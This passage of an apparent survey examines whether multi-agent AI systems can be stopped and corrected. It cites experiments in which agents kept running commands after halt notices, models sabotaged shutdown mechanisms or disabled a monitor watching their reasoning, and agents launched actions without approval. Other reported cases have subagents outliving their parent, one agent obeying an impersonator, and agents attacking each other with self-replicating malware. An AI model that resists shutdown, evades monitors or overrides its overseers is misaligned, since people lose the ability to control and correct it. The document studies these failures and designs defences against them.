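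A framework's weakness during approval pauses matters only if an agent attempts parallel actions. Khan tested whether real models do this by having four of them plan actions for LangGraph on three tasks chosen to bring out the problem, with 300 runs per model. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%): 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. The failure occurred every time a model combined the sensitive action with another call in the same turn.

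The models behaved differently on τ-bench, which Khan did not design and which consists of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. GPT-4o and Claude usually looked up information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Of 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included a change, and none of those 71 also included a lookup. GPT-4o made more than one change in 9 of its 52 turns with changes, and Claude never did. The 18% is therefore not an estimate for everyday use.

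The risk depends heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent outside actions, such as releasing software and notifying colleagues, the model started both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Booking a flight and a hotel is this kind of job. In τ-bench, 60 of the 165 tasks require at least two changes, though a model can make them one at a time.

Public reports from users partly support this. Khan found 13 that directly involved a failure to stop or resume properly: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated steps and two about cancellation. None of the five reports about parallel approvals described an action that took effect while someone was still deciding. People might not notice when this happens, but so far the evidence for it comes from experiments.

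### A gate that every action must pass

Khan's solution, SoundGate, is a separate program that each tool must consult before it acts. It applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released the same action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
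5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still start the reservation too early, but the gate holds it while the customer reads the question. Flight searches can continue in the meantime because the gate holds individual actions rather than the whole agent. If she cancels, the gate blocks a booking tool still running on a worker thread when the tool requests permission to proceed.

With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. In 20 τ-bench conversations where the software approved every change automatically, the gate released all 20 changes and typically delayed each by about a millisecond.

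The guarantee holds only if every action with an outside effect goes through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect the payment tool, that tool can still send payments after a cancellation. Khan verified the gate's rules with formal proofs, but those proofs cannot establish that a company has connected all its tools. A company can reduce this risk by having the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of acting unsupervised. Tools that act through shared files need a separate restriction.

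The gate also relies on identifiers from the company's software to recognise repeated actions. If the software gives each attempt a new identifier, the gate may release the same reservation twice. If the gate breaks down, the tools have to wait, which is sensible for payments but would be a poor arrangement for a system that has to keep acting to stay safe.

### Asking the agent to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents would stop when told to. The agents were doing a routine health check on a server, which required them to report disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs. After its first or second command, an agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

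| Where the halt appeared | Agents that stopped | Agents that mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|
| In a command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both models from 2024. After the halt, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. Putting the halt in the conversation made them notice it, but they finished the work before mentioning it. Their acknowledgment was not evidence of compliance, as with the models that acknowledged a clarification without revising their work.

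When Munirathinam repeated the test with the halt in a command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. A further experiment tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1, on a simulated task. The agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100.

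Munirathinam also had the surrounding software look for the halt notice and end the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials with a halt and in none of the 60 trials without one. The perfect score follows from the design, since the model no longer determined whether the agent stopped, but it still shows the practical advantage of putting the stop in the software that runs the agent.

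These results don't mean the agents were trying to avoid control. The task was harmless, and a model has good reason to treat command output as information, not orders. The notice also had the same formal wording in both places, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond if its own user wrote "stop".

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, some of them in up to 97% of runs. The situations were artificial, and in a benchmark of more realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. Perez points out that a model's output does nothing until a program carries it out. A company can therefore revoke the program's passwords or cut its connection, whatever the model writes.

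### Subagents that outlive their parent

Stopping the main agent does not necessarily stop the agents it started. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervisor agent but its subagents keep running unseen, with nobody in charge of them. If the travel company terminates the planner, for example, the booking agent may already have all the instructions it needs to complete the reservation. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to extend to any agents that an agent creates, but even a perfectly corrigible subagent can't obey a stop command it doesn't receive.

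Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop passes it to its subagents. In large systems, this can leave some subagents running if it depends on every agent to relay the message. Suppose a main agent starts three subagents, each of these starts three more, and each of those starts another three, for a total of 39 subagents. If each link independently delivers the stop 95% of the time, a subagent at the lowest level has a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of receiving it. On average, about five subagents keep running. The chance that the stop reaches all 39 is 0.95³⁹, or about 14%.

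A company can avoid the relay by keeping its own list of running agents and stopping each one directly. It should first block new launches so that no agent can start another subagent while the company works through the list. As a further safeguard, all subagents can use their parent's run identifier, so that a single cancellation makes a gate block all their later actions, including those of subagents missing from the list. Khan's experiments did not test this arrangement with subagents.

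Reid and colleagues also suggest automatic time limits and caps on the number of running subagents and the resources they can use. These limit the damage but do not replace a stop. A forgotten booking agent with a ten-minute limit can still make a reservation in the ninth minute.

### Agents that belong to several organisations

The travel company can in principle stop every agent it runs, but it cannot stop a hotel's booking agent, which may go on processing a request after the company's own agents have stopped. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much common control exists.

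| Who governs the agents | How far one company's stop reaches |
|---|---|
| One organisation | All the agents, if the company knows where they are running |
| Several organisations under shared rules | The company's own agents, and others only as far as the agreement allows |
| No common authority | The company's own agents, as long as it still controls them |

They illustrate the second situation with a purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent over several days. Its company allows it to spend $20,000, then realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can no longer reverse the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

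If the agent had checked its authority again just before agreeing, the correction would have arrived in time. The marketplace could also have imposed a cooling-off period before deals became final. The company can set up the check on its own, but the cooling-off period has to be in the shared rules before anything goes wrong.

Where no common authority exists, nobody can order a shutdown across the whole environment. Another organisation's agent may already be acting on information it received before the stop. Reid and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Their analysis is of possible risks, so it does not show how often stops fail in these ways.

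### Who may order a stop

A stop mechanism that works technically can still fail if nobody uses it or the wrong person does. Perez argues that a stopping system must specify what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts.

These questions are easier to answer for an escalator's emergency button, since anyone may press it and the danger is usually visible. Yet in February 2026, a man became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston, and people walked past for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed the button. He later died. With AI agents, the danger is often harder to recognise. Perez notes that an agent may cross a line through a series of small steps that each seem sensible, so no single step shows that it is time to stop.

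Agents can also obey too readily. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. A company therefore has to verify who is giving the order. SoundGate, for example, can require each approval or rejection to carry a code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

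The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, by a stop button or a similar procedure. According to Perez, it does not specify who may order the halt, what evidence they need or when the system may resume. Only seven of the 40 laws, policies and other AI governance documents that the article surveys contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems.

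Perez also used two language models to classify reported incidents of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible in principle, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. For harms such as fraud and deepfakes, the usual gap was that nobody had clear authority to intervene. A travel assistant's supervisor therefore needs both the authority to stop it and a working mechanism for doing so.

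### When a sudden stop does harm

Perez uses three cases to show that stopping a system gets harder as its parts depend more on each other. Stopping an escalator abruptly can injure the people on it. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut down equipment in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects others on the line.

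Agents can create similar problems. Suppose the travel assistant is moving the customer to a cheaper hotel. It cancels the old room, and she presses "Stop" before it books the new one. The stop may meet every condition for a good stop and still leave her without a room. The company could reduce this risk by having the assistant reserve a refundable new room before it cancels the old one, so that she has a room whenever she stops it.

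The halt notice in Munirathinam's experiments comes with a standard that lets an agent do the minimum needed to leave things in a safe state. This is reasonable when the agent can be trusted to judge what is necessary. But most of the agents in those experiments finished the whole task, and an agent could easily describe its remaining work as tidying up. It is safer for the company to decide beforehand which finishing steps are allowed and have the surrounding software block everything else.

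A stop can also affect more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and the public model was back worldwide on 1 July. A travel company that can only turn off its entire booking service would face a similar choice if one customer's agent went wrong, and might wait too long to act.

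### Compensating for an effect that has already happened

Stopping the agents doesn't cancel a reservation that the hotel has already accepted. Rollback doesn't cancel it either, because it restores only the company's own records to an earlier state. The hotel has a separate record and still expects to be paid. After a rollback, the assistant might also reserve a second room, because it would have lost its record of the first booking.

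The company needs compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as cancelling a booking and getting a refund. The offset may be incomplete, because a non-refundable room still costs 480 pounds unless the hotel makes an exception, and a follow-up message can correct an email but can't make the recipient forget it. As Reid and colleagues note, reversing something across organisations depends on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the law, all of which take much longer than agents do to act.

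Some actions have stages that need different treatment. A hotel may authorise a card payment, which sets the money aside, and collect the money later. Khan's gate can block the collection if the customer rejects it in time, but the authorisation remains until someone releases it. If the stop arrives while a request is on its way to the hotel, the company may not know whether the hotel has accepted it, and has to ask before choosing between doing nothing and cancelling.

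The cancellation is also an outside action, so it can fail, need approval or be sent twice. It can't belong to the run the customer just stopped, because the gate blocks everything from that run. The company has to start it as a new task and give that task the original booking reference.

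## Whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible

Even when a stop or a correction reaches every agent, it works only if the agents obey it. A company might try to guarantee this by making each agent corrigible, but the group can still resist correction in three ways.

| How the group resists | What happens in the travel assistant |
|---|---|
| A member resists | The planner starts a booking agent that ignores stop signals |
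| Members obey different people | The customer cancels her room, but the hotel's agent follows the hotel's orders and keeps the booking |
| Every member complies, but the group's state restores the error | All the agents accept the 120-pound budget, and that night one of them rebuilds the budget record from an old summary |

Most of the formal research is about members that resist.

### Five conditions and a compensation scheme

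Soares and colleagues considered an agent with a shutdown button. It has a normal goal, such as making cars, and a shutdown goal that replaces it when someone presses the button. They set five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It creates subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
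5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Without condition 4, an agent could obey a shutdown command but leave behind a helper that nobody can stop. None of the designs examined met all five conditions. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work, described the problem as wide open.

One approach they studied is utility indifference. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should want to keep the button working, but should want neither to prevent nor to cause a press. The designer tries to achieve this by compensating the agent when someone presses the button. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, sets the compensation at

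f = V_N − V_S,

where V_N is what the agent could still have earned from its normal goal and V_S is what it can earn from its shutdown goal. After a press, the agent's total is V_S + f = V_N, the same as if nobody had pressed the button.

The compensation also covers any damage a runaway subagent does after the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose carrying on normally is worth 20 to the agent, while shutting down is worth 8 if its subagent stops too and −12 if the subagent keeps running.

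| Compensation | No press | Press, subagent stops | Press, subagent keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| 90% of f | 20 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| All of f | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that is fully compensated for being shut down has no reason to resist the shutdown button, but it also has no reason to build subagents that stop when the button is pressed. A designer who wants stoppable subagents therefore has to add something besides compensation.

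### Holtman's car factory

Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points before people press a button and loses it 2 points afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after the sixth time step, but the agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a delay whenever it had any power to cause one, but with full compensation it never lobbied.

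The agent can also build a second production line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. One version of the subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other carries on whatever happens. Both cost the same to build.

| Design of the main agent | Which subagent it builds | Does it lobby for a later press? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full compensation | Either, as it is indifferent | No |
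| 90% compensation | Stoppable | A little |
| Full compensation and a penalty | Stoppable | No |

The agent without compensation both avoids the unstoppable line and lobbies because it stands to lose from what happens after the press. The 90% design keeps a tenth of that concern, which is enough to make the agent choose the stoppable line but also leaves a weak incentive to lobby. In the simulation, the agent lobbied twice, and the press came two steps later than with full compensation.

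The penalty avoids this trade-off. Before the press, the agent loses 10,000 points whenever an agent with the shutdown goal could not earn at least 5 from the factory's current state. In the earlier example, a value of 8 would pass and −12 would not. The penalty does not depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

Even this design stops its subagent late, because it sends the signal only after the press and the signal takes one step to arrive. In that step, the second line makes ten more petrol cars. The agent without compensation predicts the press and sends the signal just before it.

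The penalty also fails to cover every subagent. A subagent that makes only petrol engines never produces a finished petrol car, so its output is not harmful under the shutdown goal. None of Holtman's designs gives the main agent a reason to make that subagent stoppable. A rule against all unstoppable subagents would need exact definitions of "subagent" and "stopped". Holtman gives the example of a hobby club that the agent subsidises and whose members build engines for fun. The agent can end the subsidy after someone presses the stop button, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club.

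Holtman's simulations cover only a few toy worlds, but a proof shows that the design with the penalty meets the other conditions in a broad range of worlds, provided that nothing in them corrupts the agent's goals. For condition 4, the argument relies on the assumption that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents because their own plans may change. This is plausible for a planner that may need to redirect its booking agent, but not guaranteed.

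### Putting obedience first

Instead of balancing one score, a designer can give obedience priority over everything else. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate values, in this order:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible side effects
5. doing the task well

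The agent maximises a weighted sum of these values, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 would work. The worst possible result of waiting is then 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, and the best possible result of acting without approval is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the agent waits however promising the action looks.

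Nayebi extends this to tasks with many steps in which the agent can create copies or other subagents. If the agent measures its values and plans without error, it never violates the conditions. Otherwise, the probability of at least one violation over T steps is at most

ε × C × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾).

Here ε combines the errors in measurement and planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

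This bound weakens quickly as tasks get longer. With γ = 0.25, the sum in brackets is about 350,000 after ten steps, so ε must be tiny for the bound to be useful. A larger γ makes the sum grow more slowly, but suitable weights alone satisfy the theorem's conditions only if γ is below one third. An agent with such a low γ largely discounts anything beyond its next few steps. For more far-sighted agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

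The theorem meets condition 4 by assuming that every subagent inherits the five values exactly. That is a sensible rule for a company to follow, and software could enforce it when an agent starts a copy of itself. The rule does not cover a subagent from another supplier, or one whose values an attacker has changed.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, we can define an agent that misbehaves if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which is known to be impossible. A company can still verify particular agents, especially simple ones, but no single test works for every modified agent.

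Checking becomes feasible if it covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi's procedure runs the agent repeatedly in a simulation and estimates how often it violates the conditions. It is meant to accept only agents that never violate them within those steps, but the test in the proof passes any agent with an estimated rate below 25%. An agent that ignored an instruction to stop in one run out of ten could pass. A company would need a much stricter threshold and many more runs, and even then the test would not cover later steps.

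### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to make almost any goal corrigible. The designer first lets the agent refuse corrections freely, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing them. The designer then rewards each action according to how well it would turn out if the agent refused all corrections, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, and nothing that happens later changes the reward.

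In Hudson's main example, an agent has to reach a target, and on the way it may receive a shutdown signal. It can go straight to the target or make a detour to disable the signal. The values below are illustrative and use a bonus of 1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept shutdown | 3 | 11 |
| Disable the signal and refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
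| Disable the signal and accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The best action is now to go straight to the target and accept a shutdown if one comes, but only because the detour to disable the signal has a drawback. Without that drawback, the transformed goal would give the agent no reason to leave the signal alone.

An extended version of the method penalises the agent for creating subagents that are not corrigible. Hudson proves that this works if the designer already knows which actions create such subagents, and suggests that these actions include any training of a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This rule would miss a planner that creates a booking agent just by writing instructions for an existing model.

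Hudson tested the basic method in small simulated worlds and on language models. In one simulation, the shutdown signal came 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of tests in two settings, while agents trained in other ways accepted it in fewer than 10%. Some of these other agents had no option to refuse. They learned to disable the signal beforehand in 63% and 80% of tests, so forcing an agent to accept corrections can lead it to prevent them.

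The language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor watched their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected the cheating. When told to pass the tests without getting caught, they disabled the monitor in 73% of cases. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%. However, that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so they may have just followed a direct instruction. None of the experiments involved subagents.

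### Two agents that would each have waited

The designs of Holtman, Nayebi and Hudson all concern what a single agent will do or build. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that an agent can be corrigible on its own but not when another agent is present. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had studied two simpler cases in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, one of them a contest between an attacker and a defender.

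In the model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It is unsure how much its action is worth, and its estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person knows the true value u but makes mistakes, and approves with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1).

A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. Waiting therefore protects against a bad action but risks losing a good one. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as its other two options, which is the case when

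|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.48, just under the limit, will wait.

In the main example, two such agents are each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 if only its own campaign runs and a loss of 0.48 if only the other agent's campaign runs. Each cell of the table lists agent 1's expectation first and agent 2's second.

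| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either agent scraps its campaign, the other does best by asking the manager (0.49 against 0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. If both ask, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without approval. Once it does, agent 2 can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Both agents then override the manager, and neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This is the only Nash equilibrium in the table.

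Each agent has a reason to launch its own campaign without asking the manager, even though neither opposes her. If it asks, she might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign at least takes budget away from the other. If the manager always chose the most profitable option, asking would never leave an agent worse off.

Whether an agent waits when the other one acts depends on what its action adds to the joint result. For agent 1, this is

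(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂.

The agent expects this to be worth 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. The variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the agent would wait only if the expected value were 0.16 or less.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of individually corrigible agents is also corrigible if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, because what one agent adds then doesn't depend on the other. A small departure from this condition is enough to break the result. Suppose a flight agent and a hotel agent each expect their booking to be worth 0.4, and booking both brings a package discount worth 0.15. Once one agent books, the other's booking is worth 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so the second agent books without asking.

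The theorem shows that this failure is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens. The analysis covers two agents that choose at the same moment, cannot talk to each other, and know each other's beliefs. It also assumes that every agent can act without approval. A gate that every action must pass, like the one in Khan's tests of stopping, removes that ability. Nayebi's ordering should also help, because it makes an agent wait regardless of what it expects from the task, but nobody has tested it on such a group.

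### When the agents obey different people

Both advertising agents answer to one manager, but the hotel's agent in the travel example answers to the hotel. It can refuse the customer's order and still be fully corrigible, because she has no authority over it. Making each agent more obedient to its own side does not settle such a conflict.

In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once or wait for its own government.

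| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

Both countries do best if both systems wait. But if one system expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. There is one equilibrium in which both wait and another in which both act, so the outcome depends on what each system expects of the other. The researchers chose these numbers as an illustration and did not derive them from their model. They leave a full analysis of cases with several overseers to future work.

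An experiment by Anthropic suggests how conflicts between agents can escalate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how agents working on the same code received conflicting goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. No person tried to correct them, so the experiment does not show whether they would have obeyed. Anderson also points out that training agents to resist manipulation by other agents may make them more attached to their current goals and less corrigible.

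None of the theorems can replace rules that the travel company and the hotel have agreed in advance.

### When every agent complies and the error returns

None of these formal results covers a group in which every agent complies but stored information brings the error back. The five conditions concern what agents do about a button and which agents they create. Hudson's definition concerns changes to an agent's goal, and the agents in the off-switch game make a single decision with fixed beliefs. A summary in a shared memory is not an agent, so it cannot violate any of these conditions. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents rebuilt a message board after OpenAI had cleared it, but those agents were already breaking rules, so the incident is not a clear example of this problem.

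Nayebi's requirement to tell the truth comes closest, because it penalises any false statement, including one that an agent sincerely repeats from memory. The agent still needs a way to know that the statement is false. Nayebi suggests checking statements against retrieved documents, but if the agent retrieves the old summary from the shared memory, the check will confirm the wrong budget.

A simple model shows that agents can erase a correction even when each one obeys its instructions perfectly. Suppose the travel assistant's memory records the budget in five entries, all wrong, and the customer corrects one to 120 pounds. Each night, an agent instructed to keep the memory consistent picks an entry at random and rewrites it to match another random entry. A right entry is as likely to replace a wrong one as the reverse, so the expected number of right entries stays at one. All five entries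 will eventually agree, with a one in five chance that they agree on 120 pounds and a four in five chance that the correction is lost.

Correcting four of the five entries would raise the chance to 80%. Real systems don't rewrite their memories at random, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the same model, if the software never lets an agent overwrite the one entry the customer corrected, the right figure eventually spreads to all five.
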